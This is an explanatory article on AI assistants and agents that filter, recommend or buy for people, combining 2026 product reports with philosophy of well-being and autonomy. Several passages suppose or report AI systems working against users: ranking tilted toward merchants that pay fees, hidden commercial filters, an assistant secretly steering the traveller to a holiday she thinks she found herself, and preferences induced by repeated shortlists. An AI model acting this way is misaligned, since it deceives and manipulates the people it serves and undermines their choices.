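# AI systems that choose for people: effects on autonomy, preferences and well-being

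## How an AI system chooses for a person

AI systems that choose for people search more options than a person could examine and pick out what they estimate the person wants. Recommender systems rank films, songs or news for a viewer. Assistants suggest a few hotels when someone asks for one, and purchasing agents also place the order. People have long let travel agents, editors and shop buyers narrow their options, but software searches far more widely and can keep a record of a person's earlier choices to use the next time. Philosophers, economists, psychologists and computer scientists study how this affects people's well-being, their control over their lives, and what they come to want.

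### From a million holidays to three

A traveller asks an assistant for a quiet week by the sea in June for no more than €1,500. The assistant can access 200 pairs of outbound and return flights for her dates and 5,000 lodgings along the coast she has in mind. Any pair of flights can be combined with any lodging, which gives 200 × 5,000 = 1,000,000 possible holidays. At ten seconds each, without sleep, she would need almost four months to look at them all. These figures are hypothetical but plausible. In a November 2026 press release, the source for The Tribune's *Agodas AI Assistant Brings Travel Planning and Booking into One Conversation*, the booking platform Agoda said its app had more than 6 million properties and over 130,000 flight routes.

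Those million holidays are the option set, which is everything that could be chosen, whether or not the person ever sees it. The assistant first has to gather these options, and what it finds depends partly on which companies give it access. Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in September 2026, and Amazon blocked it from its store the same month, according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*. Delta and United Airlines do not allow agents to buy tickets, according to Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026). If the traveller's assistant has no access to an airline, that airline's flights are missing from the option set, rather than ranked low within it.

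Next the assistant needs a preference estimate, a model of what she wants that it infers from her instructions, her past choices or other data. Products base this estimate on different data. *AI as a travel agent* (IO+, 2026) reports that the Dutch service Away.ai uses a conversation to collect information about users' preferences, travel companions, budget and dates. *Spotify tests Prompted Playlist feature for personalised music discovery* (Kumari, 2026) describes a feature that combines a typed request with the user's listening history and current charts.

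Our traveller typed "quiet", which could mean no nightclubs, no children or no other people at all. Her booking history may help, but it doesn't include her reasons. Last year she booked a guesthouse outside a village, perhaps for the silence or perhaps because nothing else was free that week. A system can also make a cruder mistake, such as getting the destination wrong, and then ranking the hotels there well won't help. Engadget's *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (2026) cites a law firm's example of an AI concierge that booked a non-refundable hotel in Naples, Florida, for someone flying to Naples, Italy.

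Then comes scoring. A very simple version gives every holiday a mark between 0 and 1 for price, for quiet and for flight times, multiplies each mark by a weight for how much she seems to care about it, and adds up:

score = (price weight × price mark) + (quiet weight × quiet mark) + (flight weight × flight mark)

A system choosing a holiday might score a cheap room above a harbour bar 0.9 for price, 0.4 for quiet and 0.8 for flights, and a more expensive farmhouse 0.5, 0.9 and 0.7. If it estimates the traveller's weights as 0.5 for price, 0.3 for quiet and 0.2 for flights, the harbour room wins by 0.73 to 0.66. If the weights for price and quiet are swapped, the farmhouse wins by 0.74 to 0.63. The choice changes with the estimate of the traveller, even though the holidays stay the same. Few commercial systems use such a simple sum. Many learn their scoring from what earlier users clicked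 or bought, and a language model can rank options with no explicit weights, but the ranking still depends on an estimate of what the person wants.

A score can also include factors unrelated to what the person wants. In September 2025, OpenAI added a purchase button called Instant Checkout to ChatGPT. The system ranked merchants selling the same item by availability, price, quality and whether they had enabled Instant Checkout, according to MacRumors' *You Can Now Buy Stuff Directly in ChatGPT* (2025). OpenAI collected a fee on Instant Checkout sales, but said that it gave such items no preference in product results and that it considered Instant Checkout when ranking merchants to improve the user's experience. The feature later struggled, as Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) noted, but companies still have an incentive to favor sales that earn them a fee. Meta,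 for example, plans to charge businesses for transactions that go through Muse.

In the last step, the assistant either acts on its ranking or shows the person a shortlist of a few options. The traveller gets three holidays, each with a price, some photographs and a sentence of explanation. She doesn't see the other 999,997 or the weights used to rank them. She cannot find out that the fourth holiday missed the list by a hundredth of a point, or that a rule meant to screen out frauds excluded every lodging with fewer than twenty reviews, including a guesthouse she would have loved.

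On a booking site, she could have scrolled down or sorted by another column, though in practice she would have missed most of the options there too, because nobody reads hundreds of pages of results. *AI agents are deciding who captures the value* (Manchon et al., 2026) draws the same contrast for shopping. A store's results page mixes labelled advertisements with ordinary listings, while an agent's user gets a short list and cannot tell whether its order reflects quality or a seller's payment. Some designs partly explain their choices. Spotify attaches a short note to each track in a Prompted Playlist to explain why it is there, but the notes don't cover the tracks that were left out.

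### Four degrees of handing over

How much the traveller gives up depends on where the assistant stops. The table sets out four stopping points for the same holiday.

| Degree | What the assistant does | What the traveller still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Removes holidays that break her dates or budget and sorts the rest | Which holiday to take, how far down the list to read, and how to sort it |
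| Advising | Recommends three holidays and gives reasons | Which of the three to book, or whether to ask for others |
| Setting a default | Reserves one holiday and books it on Friday unless she refuses | Whether to refuse, and what to do instead |
| Acting as a delegate | Picks a holiday, books it and pays | The instructions and limits she gives beforehand |

An AI delegate, as the term is used here, is a system that makes a choice for a person and acts on it. An advisory system leaves the person to act. A default falls between the two, because the system acts on its choice unless the person objects. If a system chooses a holiday for someone who is too busy to respond, it books the same trip whether it is a default or a delegate. The default differs only if she is paying attention, since she can then decline the trip.

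Each degree includes the ones above it, because a delegate also has to filter. Filtering removes nearly all the alternatives, even though it sounds like the mildest of the four. A system that narrows a million holidays to three has removed 999,997 of them, leaving only two for the person to reject. A person who insists on making the final choice herself keeps some control, but she can choose only from the options that the system left in.

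Many products now on sale don't fit neatly into any of the rows. The agent searches, chooses one item, fills in the order form and waits for the user to approve. She can refuse, and unlike a default, the purchase doesn't go through unless she acts. But she sees only one item, and if she approves it without asking for alternatives, she has authorised the payment but left the comparison to the agent.

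### Three questions about one holiday

Suppose the traveller goes to the farmhouse and comes home happy. The assistant may have served her well in one respect, since the restful week probably improved her well-being. Well-being, or welfare, means how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well, so they also disagree about what else we would need to know to be confident that the assistant served her well.

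Whether the choice was hers is a separate question, which involves both agency and autonomy. Agency is the capacity to act and achieve one's aims. An assistant can clearly increase it. She wanted a quiet week by the sea, and she was able to arrange one in five minutes instead of five evenings. Autonomy is governing one's life by one's own aims and standards. It depends on whose standards the assistant used to rank the options, and whether she would accept the weights if she saw them. A person can gain agency and lose autonomy at the same time, for instance when an assistant gets her quickly and cheaply to a place that suits the average customer.

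In August 2026 a US appeals court lifted an order that had stopped Perplexity's browser agent from shopping on Amazon. The judges reasoned that the agent acts only when its user tells it to, so "it is the user who 'accesses' Amazon's computers" (quoted in Manchon). This reasoning attributes the visit to the user but leaves open how much of the choice was hers.

The assistant's choices can also affect what she wants later. Suppose it books her a quiet week on the coast five summers in a row, and by the sixth she wants nothing else. She may have discovered what she likes, or the assistant's shortlists may never have included the mountains. A preference that the choosing system caused, on purpose or as a by-product, is an induced preference, and from the outside it can look exactly like a discovered one. The influence can also broaden her tastes, since Away.ai also suggests destinations that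 its users might not have thought of. Even when she welcomes a new taste, there is still a question of how she acquired it.

Whether a person took part in a choice and whether the result was good for her can vary independently. She can have a wonderful week that she had no part in choosing, or a miserable one that she chose carefully after reading every review. Companies and researchers often use satisfaction ratings, which bear most directly on whether the result was good for her. After a system has chosen for her for five summers, the ratings become less reliable even for that purpose, because they may partly measure how far her tastes have moved toward what the system offers.

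### What these systems can do in late 2026

By November 2026, an agent could handle a purchase from request to payment, though most of the large products required the user's approval before paying. Much of what follows comes from company announcements, which are decent evidence of what a product permits but poor evidence of how well it chooses.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November for a limited group of paying subscribers in the United States. Its agents, called dots, find the goods. The user then sees the merchant, items, total and card, and confirms the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet*. Muse has a similar check, as Engadget noted. Anthropic's Claude Duet, an agent for professionals and small businesses in preview since October, also needs approval for each purchase. The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet*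 added that Anthropic bars it from trading stocks or moving money between accounts even if the user agrees. ETV Bharat's *Claude Duet* (2026) reported that Anthropic also designed Duet to ask before it sends a message, signs a document or deletes anything. Visa told Fortune (2026) in June that it expected people to approve most agent purchases at first.

Walmart announced in October that customers would be able to let an outside agent buy without asking, up to a limit such as $50, $100 or $200. By default, customers must still approve every purchase, and Walmart may ask for approval even below the limit, according to Medianews' *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy*. OpenAI plans similar rules for its wallet but left them out of the first release.

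Amazon lets a shopper tell its assistant to buy a particular pair of headphones once the price falls to $75, and the order then goes through on her default payment method. When Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing* tested the feature, the shopper had to tick a box marked "Auto Buy" in advance and had 24 hours to cancel the order. The system decides only when to buy, since the shopper has already chosen the headphones and the price. Walmart's spending limit can allow more delegation, because an agent may pick the product as well.

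In Britain, rules that require active consent at the point of sale have largely kept fully autonomous buying off the market, Downes explained for the consumer group Which? in *I'm a consumer rights expert, here's what you should know*. In a partly autonomous trial there in November, a Papa John's agent suggested nine pizzas, the customers confirmed the order, and the agent paid from a bank account within preset limits, according to TechRadar's *Nine Papa John's pizzas, no credit card*.

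The traveller in the example could now hand over nearly everything except the final approval. TTG Italia's *Booking Holdings* reported that Vayo, an AI travel agent from Booking Holdings, can book flights, lodging, trains, restaurants and car hire in one conversation, but it is open only to members of a private test, and the traveller must approve each booking. The Paypers' *Travelport, Mastercard complete live agentic flight booking* described a live sale in which an agent found, paid for and ticketed a flight after the customer had confirmed the flight and the fare. Mastercard tied the payment to that confirmation, so a mismatch would have stopped the payment. This protects the traveller from paying for a flight she never agreed to, but it doesn't show her whether the agent passed over a better one.

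Keverenge reported in *Spotify just gave Meta Muse the keys to your music* (2026) that Muse can start a song or podcast on its own, using the user's calendar to decide when. A bad song choice wastes only about three minutes, which may be why the listener doesn't have to approve it with a fingerprint. An AI assistant can also pass a request to Spotify, whose own software then selects the audio, according to EconoTimes' *Spotify Aims to Handle Music Requests Routed Through AI Assistants* (2026). Hypebot's *Spotify Now Lets Listeners Tell Its Algorithm What They Want* (2026) described a Taste Profile that lets eligible subscribers influence Spotify's estimate of their preferences directly, by writing what they want to hear next.

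It is less clear how many people use agents to buy things. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, claimed in October that more than 10 million people had started using Muse, that shopping was the most common use, and that the average purchase was $200, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*. Search Engine Journal's *Businesses Treat Your AI Agent 3 Different Ways* reported that the delivery company DoorDash had 993 million orders of all kinds in a single quarter, but that its chief executive said it had only ever received "maybe several hundred" from outside agents. Both figures can be right, since Zuckerberg counted people who had started using an agent and didn't say how many purchases they made.

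## What theories of well-being say about being chosen for

Suppose the assistant now acts entirely alone, and the traveller chooses nothing. It sees that she has a free week in June, picks the farmhouse by the sea, pays for it and sends her the tickets. Its estimate of what she would enjoy also happens to be perfect, so this is the one of the million holidays that she would have enjoyed most. She goes and has a lovely week.

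Whether this was good for her is a narrower question than whether the assistant should have done it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* similarly notes that a gift to charity may be morally good, and good for the people who get the money, without being good for the giver. The assistant might wrong the traveller by spending her money unasked and still leave her better off.

Most philosophers sort theories of well-being into three families: hedonism, desire-satisfaction theories and objective-list theories. Derek Parfit set out this division in 1984, and *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* reproduces it. Life-satisfaction theory and the capability approach are worth adding because social scientists and policymakers draw on both.

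### What each theory counts

According to hedonism, well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Its main appeal is the thought that nothing could benefit me unless I enjoyed it. Jeremy Bentham measured a pleasure by its length and its intensity, and neither depends on who made the booking, so a hedonist should count the traveller's enjoyment of the farmhouse in full even though the assistant chose it. But a hedonist also counts how she feels about planning the trip. If she likes spending winter evenings over maps and reviews, the assistant has taken away that pleasure, but if she hates planning, it has spared her the work as well as finding her a holiday she enjoys.

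If well-being is measured by adding up pleasure, as Bentham proposed, then a long enough life as an oyster that feels only faint pleasure must be better than eighty years of rich human life. Many people say they would refuse the oyster's life however long it lasted. A feed that supplies faintly pleasant videos every evening for decades offers a similar exchange, with a large amount of faint pleasure in place of richer experience. John Stuart Mill answered by ranking some pleasures above others in quality, but critics have long replied that he was then counting something besides pleasantness.

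Desire-satisfaction theories hold that well-being consists in getting what one wants. Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *A Defence of the Desire Theory of Well-being*, reduces these theories to two claims: only the fulfilment or frustration of a person's relevant desires makes her better or worse off in itself, and the size of the effect is proportional to the strength of the desire. The main argument for them is that a person's good must be something she would find at least somewhat attractive. Economists also had a practical reason to favour them, because they could observe choices but not pleasure.

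On this theory, the value of choosing depends only on how strongly the traveller wants to choose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she wants quiet with strength 6, the sea with strength 3, and to pick her own holidays with strength 4. The farmhouse the assistant chose gives her a well-being of 6 + 3 − 4 = 5, and would give her 13 if she had chosen it herself. A noisy room by the harbour that she chose herself would give her −6 + 3 + 4 = 1, so she is better off with the assistant's choice. But if she wanted to choose with strength 7, the assistant's farmhouse would give her 2 and the noisy room 4.

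It also matters which desires count. Suppose a young monk who has lived in a monastery since childhood is offered work outside as a cook or a gardener. He stays because he has no idea what either life is like, though he might have been better off leaving. On informed-desire theories, his well-being depends on what he would want if he knew all the relevant facts. An assistant that has searched a million holidays may be well placed to judge what a traveller who has seen none would want with full information. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that she must actually have the desire. If full information would make her want the farmhouse but she doesn't want it now, the booking doesn't benefit her until she does, which will probably happen once she is sitting in the garden. A theorist who counts the benefit anyway has moved to an objective-list theory and is using desires to find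 out what belongs on the list.

On an objective-list theory, some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for a person even if she neither enjoys nor wants them. Supporters argue that people want to write a great novel because they think it worth writing, and that it would be odd if wanting to write it made it worthwhile. Critics find the theory élitist. Some list theorists respond with a hybrid view, on which the items benefit only people who also enjoy or want them. Others put autonomy on the list, so that living one's own life in an informed and reflective way is itself good for a person. If autonomy is on the list, the farmhouse holiday lacks something good, though one unchosen week is a small part of a life.

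Life-satisfaction theories, notably defended by L. W. Sumner, identify well-being with a person's own judgement of how her life is going. Psychologists often measure something close to this with questionnaires. The theory is attractive because nobody else decides whether her life is good. The farmhouse helps if it makes her think better of her life, and choosing for herself matters only if it affects that judgement. One week may not affect it at all. The theory also seems to imply that she can raise her well-being just by lowering her standards. A defender can require that the judgement be well informed and truly her own, but then it matters how she acquired her standards, and a system that has been choosing for her may have helped shape them.

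The economist Amartya Sen began the capability approach in the 1970s, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed it further. It is more a framework for assessing lives than a complete theory of well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) defines functionings as what a person actually does and is, such as travelling or being well nourished. Capabilities are the person's real opportunities to achieve these functionings. A woman with the right to vote lacks the capability to vote if the polling station is 200 kilometres away and she has no transport. Sen argued against measuring lives by resources, because someone who has to buy a wheelchair can do less with the same income than someone who does not. He also argued against measuring them by pleasure, because people living in deprivation may lower their expectations and be content with little.

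The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* recounts Sen's example of two people, one fasting and one starving. They are equally undernourished, but only the one who is fasting could have eaten. In the same way, the traveller's freedom depends on whether she could have gone elsewhere. She has that freedom if she can cancel the farmhouse and book the mountains. If the booking is non-refundable and uses up her only leave, she still gets the week but not the freedom. The assistant may even have increased her capability, because she was always free to compare a million holidays but, like the distant voter, could not use that freedom in practice.

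Not every lost option matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the ability to choose between two equally effective brands of washing liquid as an example of a morally neutral capability. Missing out on a second farmhouse much like the first probably matters no more than losing that choice.

Capability theorists disagree about how much control a person needs. Philip Pettit's *Freedom in the Spirit of Sen* distinguishes direct from indirect freedom in Sen's work. A person has direct freedom when her choice determines what happens, and indirect freedom when things turn out as she would have chosen. An assistant that picks her holiday can give her indirect freedom, but only if it picks the one she would have chosen, even if she would enjoy another more. Begon, in *Policy Without Paternalism*, understands capabilities as opportunities to exercise control in certain areas of life,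 while Nussbaum understands them as opportunities to perform valuable functionings. A traveller who can take a holiday whenever she likes but has no say in where she goes may have the capability in Nussbaum's sense but not in Begon's.

| Theory | Was the farmhouse good for her? | What produces the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Yes, and just as good as if she had chosen it, if the total pleasure is the same | Only pleasure and pain count |
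| Actual-desire theory | Yes if she wanted such a week, but less so if she also wanted to choose | Each desire counts by its strength |
| Informed-desire theory | Yes if she wants it and would still want it knowing the facts | Information filters her desires, but she must actually have them |
| Objective-list theory | Partly, if autonomy is on the list | Some goods count whether or not she wants them |
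| Life-satisfaction theory | Yes if it improves her view of her life | Her own overall judgement counts |
| Capability approach | The week was a good one, but her freedom depends on whether she could have done otherwise | Real opportunities count as well as results |

### Wants that reach beyond one's own life

Desire-satisfaction theory, which seems the natural fit for systems that work from a preference estimate, faces what philosophers call the scope problem. People want many things that have little to do with how their own lives go. In an example of Parfit's, you talk to a sick stranger on a train and come to want them to recover. They do, but you never hear about it. It is hard to believe that your life went better because they recovered.

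Desire theorists could accept that the stranger's recovery benefits you, but few do. Most try to count only some desires, but the obvious restriction, to desires about oneself, excludes too much. Heathwood (2019) points out in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* that when a fan's team wins, this is surely good for her, even though her desire was about the team.

Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, proposes that a desire has four parts: who has it, what it is for, how strong it is, and for whose sake the person has it. Two fathers can want their daughters to win an award equally strongly, one for his daughter's sake and the other for his own. On Barrett's view, only what a person wants for her own sake adds to her well-being. This may seem to assume the idea of well-being that it is meant to explain. Barrett replies that "for whose sake" is a basic feature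 of desires, and that nothing else accounts for the difference between the two fathers.

This may well rescue the theory, but it doesn't help an assistant much. Suppose the traveller always books ground-floor rooms when her mother comes along. Her booking history shows that she wanted those rooms, and perhaps how much, but not for whose sake. An assistant that learns to book them will help her do what she wants without necessarily making her own life go better. Sen allows for this by distinguishing the freedom to pursue one's own well-being from the freedom to pursue other goals, such as fighting for global justice even if that means giving up a promising career.

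### What a click records

Some kinds of wanting may not matter to people's well-being, even when they want something for themselves. Heathwood borrows a story in which a man is about to go for a walk after a morning's work when he gets a note from a deeply depressed friend. With a sinking heart, he goes to see the friend instead. Nobody forced him, so in one sense he wanted to go, but in another sense he didn't, because only the walk appealed to him.

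Heathwood distinguishes behavioural desire, a disposition to act so as to bring something about, from genuine attraction, which means finding the thing appealing and being at least a little enthusiastic about it. He argues that only genuine attraction matters to well-being, and supports this with cases that cause trouble for simpler desire theories. Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong craving every morning, which the addict can always satisfy for free. If every satisfied desire counts, the addict gains something each day. Warren Quinn imagined a man whose condition makes him turn on a radio whenever he sees that it is off, though he has no interest in it. If neither is attracted to what he does, Heathwood can say that neither benefits from doing it.

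Heathwood's restriction is hard to accept in some cases. He accepts that a being that pursues goals without caring about any of them gains nothing from winning a game of chess, and most readers will probably agree. It is harder to agree about a woman with severe depression who finishes a degree that she thinks worthwhile but can't feel enthusiastic about. On his view, the degree doesn't benefit her in itself unless some of its appeal comes back.

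A recommender trained on clicks learns to predict which items a person will click on, and promotes the most likely ones. Heathwood defines the strength of a behavioural desire by choice, so if a person picks one of five options, that is the one she most wants in this sense. Clicks are choices, so they are direct evidence of behavioural desire. They are evidence of attraction only to the extent that attraction makes people click, and habit, worry or a sense of duty can also do so.

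Suppose two people open the same gossip page forty times a day. One enjoys it. The other has an urge to open it but sees nothing appealing in doing so, like the man in Quinn's example who turns on any radio he sees is off. Their click records are identical, so a system trained only on those records has to treat them alike, and more clicks of the same kind won't change that. On Heathwood's theory, opening the page benefits only the first person.

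This argument follows from the definitions and isn't a finding about any particular product. Attraction usually leads people to act, so clicks are still some evidence of it. But clicks are an imperfect record even of behavioural desire, because people can click only on what the system shows them, while Heathwood's ranking also covers what they would choose if they could. Economists have favoured the behavioural sense partly because choices are easy to measure, but Heathwood says this is no indication that the theory is true.

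### Two machines

Heathwood adds that if the drug did appeal to Parfit's addict every morning and had no bad effects, getting him hooked would benefit him, much like introducing a friend to a new hobby. By the same reasoning, a system that brought people to love whatever it could easily supply would benefit them. Two thought experiments challenge theories that judge well-being only by how pleased or satisfied people end up.

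In 1974, Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that would give you whatever experiences you would most value, such as that of writing a great novel. You wouldn't know you were on it, and it would never break down. Nozick thought plugging in for life would be a big mistake, because we want to do things, not only feel as if we were doing them. If he is right, two lives can contain the same pleasure without being equally good, so hedonism is false.

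The sea at the farmhouse is real, so the traveller isn't in Nozick's experience machine. But *The Desire Machine*, a paper on desire-satisfaction theory, describes that machine as the extreme case of a common phenomenon, pleasure based on a false belief. An assistant could easily cause such pleasure. Suppose the traveller is proud of having found the farmhouse herself, when in fact the assistant arranged for her to come across it. For a hedonist, the deception doesn't make her worse off as long as she never finds out.

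Hedonists can explain why people recoil from the experience machine. Someone who aims directly at pleasure tends to miss it, because she can't lose herself in a book or a game. People who believe that such activities matter in themselves probably get more pleasure from them. That belief would be useful even if only pleasure mattered, so its popularity is only weak evidence that it is true. This explanation shows how the intuition could be mistaken, but not that it is. It also helps to ask which life goes better for the person living it rather than whether you would plug in, since you might refuse for your children's sake. Even then, the thought experiment counts against hedonism, though it doesn't refute it for someone prepared to distrust the intuition.

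Desire-satisfaction theory avoids Nozick's problem, because on his machine you never write the novel you wanted to write. The desire machine, which alters your brain so that you want everything that actually happens, is an objection to this theory. The traveller would come out delighted by the cancelled flight, the noisy room and every injustice in the news. She would have no reason to change anything, and would slide into lethargy. Yet all her desires would be satisfied, so the theory implies that the machine is good for her. Restricting the theory to genuine attraction doesn't seem to help, because she really does like it all.

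*The Desire Machine* builds up to this case from the fact that people's desires change throughout their lives. A desire theorist needs a way to tell good changes from bad ones. If the standard is the desires a person had before the change, almost any change looks like a mistake, and we should all have kept our childhood desires. If it is the desires she has afterwards, she does better to acquire ones that are easy to satisfy, such as a desire to take up woodworking rather than to go to Mars, and the easiest to satisfy are desires for what is already the case.

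One reply is that new desires should grow coherently out of old ones, whereas the machine replaces them wholesale. But a forty-year-old's desires hardly grow coherently out of those she had at five, and growing up isn't a mistake. The reply also gives a person at most a reason not to enter the machine. Once she had been through it, she would still have more satisfied desires and so count as better off.

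*The Desire Machine* proposes instead that a satisfied desire adds more to well-being the more fitting it is, meaning the more its object is worth wanting. To take invented numbers again, six satisfied desires with a fittingness of 0.9 add up to 5.4, while ten with a fittingness of 0.3 add up to only 3. What is fitting can vary between individuals, as dog food is fitting for a dog to want though not for its owner. But well-being then no longer depends only on what the person herself wants, and many people were attracted to the desire theory because it did.

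A desire theorist can also accept that the machine's users are well off and explain away our horror, as hedonists do with Nozick's experience machine. Otherwise, the case defeats the simple theory on which every satisfied desire counts by its strength alone. It is also a problem for hedonism, since the machine's users are full of pleasure, and for life-satisfaction theories, since a similar machine could adjust people's judgements about their lives. It is much less of a problem for the objective list and the capability approach, because someone who never tries to do anything lacks much of what either counts as good, however content she is.

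### Good selection and choosing as such

Under each of these theories, the farmhouse week can be at least partly good for the traveller. The test for the assistant is also similar under each theory. Its choice has to be good for this particular person, and scoring an option highly doesn't make it good for her, nor does her clicking on it. Even a theorist who thinks friendship is good for everyone needs to know whether she would be happier visiting a friend than sitting alone by the sea.

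The theories disagree about someone who is perfectly content never to choose. A hedonist would say she loses nothing. A desire theorist would agree if she has no wish to choose, and so would a life-satisfaction theorist if she is happy with her life as a whole. If autonomy is on the objective list, she lacks something good, even though she doesn't miss it. On the capability approach, it depends on whether she could go back to making the decisions herself. A cancel button may be enough for one holiday, but after twenty years of leaving everything to the assistant, she might not know how to start choosing for herself.

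Sen (1987) notes in *Freedom of Choice* that Aristotle forcefully discussed the idea that free choice is central to a good life. A hedonist can accept this idea only if choosing makes people happier or leads them to better results, and a desire theorist can also accept it if people want to choose.

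## Why it may matter that a person chooses

Many people think choosing matters for more than the pleasure it gives or the results it brings. Philosophers who agree usually appeal to autonomy, but they disagree about what it requires. Some consider only how a person relates to her own desires. Others also consider her options, so in their view an assistant that narrows a million possible holidays to three can affect her autonomy without changing what she wants.

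### Endorsing desires and having options

Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people have desires about their own desires. He compared two addicts who both crave and take the same drug. One hates his craving and wishes he didn't act on it, while the other is glad to have it. Frankfurt thought the reluctant addict was more a bystander than an agent when he took the drug.

Gerald Dworkin gave a similar account of autonomy, in which an autonomous person can step back from her desires and then accept them or try to change them in light of her values. Someone who opens a gossip page forty times a day passes this test if she is content with the habit after thinking it over, but not if she wants to be rid of it.

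A person can also endorse her desires without living on her own terms. In *Autonomy and Options*, Steven Wall imagines a person who reflects very well and approves of her desires, but someone else controls her surroundings to steer her reflection. Dworkin guarded against this by requiring that nobody had manipulated the reflection itself. This requirement is hard to check when a system has spent years shaping both what a person watches and her idea of what is worth watching.

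Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), described autonomous people as part authors of their own lives. They need suitable mental abilities, independence from coercion and manipulation, and an adequate range of options. To illustrate the need for adequate options, Raz imagined a man who falls into a pit with enough food to survive. The man can decide whether to eat now or later, or scratch his ear. Nobody has manipulated him, and he makes choices all day, but none of them affects how his life goes. An endless feed of short videos may offer thousands of choices of much the same kind.

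Options matter even to someone who gets what she wants. In another of Wall's cases, you weigh several options and pick the best, then learn that it was the only one you had. An assistant could easily cause this by showing the traveller three holidays when two have already sold out. If she picks the farmhouse, she gets the same week and endorses it as warmly as if all three had been available. But Wall thinks her choice lacked something, because autonomy depends partly on what she could have done had she decided differently.

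Raz asked what makes a range of options adequate. Wall asks which range is best for a person, assuming that autonomy is part of what makes a life go well. Even if a person already has enough options, there is a reason to add another that would interest them. Wall nevertheless rejects giving everyone as many and as varied options as possible, for two reasons. People have an interest in being able to close off options, as they do when they marry. And some options lure people where they didn't want to go, like the sirens' song in the story of Ulysses.

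The quality of the options therefore matters, as well as their number and variety. They have to appeal to the person by her own standards and also be worth pursuing. Some are what Wall calls vital, which means she needs them to continue the life she has already chosen. His example is a man who has organised his life around a family farm. If market pressures drive family farms out of business, he may no longer have an adequate range of options, even if many other jobs are open to him.

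The same can happen on a small scale with an assistant. Suppose the traveller meets the same friends every June at a shabby guesthouse. A system that scores lodgings by average guest rating would drop it. This wouldn't harm most customers, but she would lose an option that matters more to her than hundreds of better-rated hotels. So how long a shortlist should be and what should be on it depend on the plans each person already has.

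Wall also argues that how an option disappears matters less than many writers suppose. A traveller can't take a flight that is missing from the shortlist, whether fog has closed the airport or the airline blocks the assistant. Unjustified interference does some further harm by casting a shadow over the remaining options, but Wall thinks this harm is very small when a stranger interferes and large when an employer or a spouse does. He doesn't discuss assistants, but one that the traveller consults every day and trusts is probably closer to a spouse than to a stranger, so a hidden commercial filter might harm her more than the loss of a few flights would suggest.

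### Mill's two arguments

John Stuart Mill argued in two ways in *On Liberty* (1859) for letting people choose for themselves, and a good AI system affects the two arguments very differently.

One reason it may matter that a person chooses is that she knows her own case best. Mill thought that even the most ordinary person knows her own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. He was comparing her with neighbours, officials and public opinion. A system with ten years of her bookings and ratings might predict better than she can which hotel she will enjoy. If it does, the same argument that supported leaving the decision to her rather than her neighbours supports handing it to the system.

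Some of the argument would remain. She may have quarrelled yesterday with the friend she always travels with, and the assistant wouldn't know if she had told no one. Mill also pointed out that each person is the one most interested in their own well-being. A company that earns a fee on the booking may know a great deal about her and still not put her interests first. But these are reasons to doubt a particular assistant, and they weaken as it learns more and its incentives improve.

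Mill's other argument is that judgement, like a muscle, develops only through use. People who do something merely because it is the custom make no choice, he wrote, and get no practice in telling what is best or in wanting it. This argument holds even if an AI system knows a person better than she knows herself, because it doesn't depend on her choosing well. A better assistant may make the problem worse by giving her less reason to practise. Mill also imagined automatons in human form that could build houses, grow corn and try court cases, and he thought it would be a considerable loss to exchange people for them.

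The argument gives no reason to choose one's own kettle, since comparing wattages probably develops very little. A critic could add that people often lose skills without harm, as most can no longer shoe a horse, and ask why anyone should keep the ability to choose if an assistant always chooses well. One answer is that people need judgement to notice when the assistant is wrong, though this matters less as the assistant becomes more reliable. Mill's own answer was that developed faculties are part of a good human life, whatever their use. For someone who rejects that, the argument has little force once assistants are good enough. The argument also assumes that people who stop choosing get worse at it, which experiments can test.

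### A kettle, a gift and a home

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon distinguished three kinds of value that a choice can have, which explain why the same person might happily delegate one purchase and refuse to delegate another. A choice can have instrumental value because choosing for yourself tends to get you what you will like. It can have representative value because it can express your taste, attention or feelings only if you make it yourself. It can have symbolic value because people normally expect adults to make certain decisions for themselves, so taking one away from you can suggest that you aren't competent.

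A kettle has to boil water, fit on the counter and not break, so choosing one has mainly instrumental value. If an assistant can predict better than a buyer can which kettle she will be satisfied with, she has little reason to choose it herself. The choice can still sometimes have symbolic value. If her children have a kettle delivered because they think she can no longer buy one herself, she may resent it, however good the kettle is.

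When a woman buys her brother a gift, an assistant might well predict better than she can what he would enjoy. But part of what he receives is evidence that she thought about him. If an assistant remembered his birthday, chose the gift and wrote the card, that evidence is mostly gone, and he may feel cheated if he finds out. The gift would still reflect her attention to him if she told the assistant that he has been talking about beekeeping since March and asked it to find the best book on the subject.

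All three values are high when a person chooses a home. She will live with the result for years. The rooms she picks, and what she puts in them, show something about her, both to herself and to visitors. And where to live is one of the decisions that many societies expect an adult to make. An assistant could still search the listings and leave her ten flats to compare, since the representative value lies mostly in that final comparison. If it instead buys and furnishes the flat for her, she may like living there but not feel that the home is hers.

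Scanlon's instrumental value, like Mill's argument from knowledge, weakens as the assistant gets better at predicting. Representative value doesn't, because however well the assistant predicts, its choice can't be an expression of the person. Symbolic value depends on who decided that she shouldn't choose. If she asked the assistant to take over, its choosing for her doesn't imply that she is incompetent.

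### The $250 gift

A powerful helper can leave all the work to a person and still control the result. *Free to Optimize* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2009) describes an AI whose goal is for a woman to end up with at least $1,000,000. From its knowledge of her mind and surroundings, it predicts that she will earn $999,750 by herself. It therefore gives her $250, and she earns the rest as predicted.

She made 99.975% of the money by one way of counting. But if she had been going to do nothing, the AI would have predicted that and given her the full million. Counted this way, she would have ended up with a million however hard she worked, and her effort affected only how much of it the AI had to pay.

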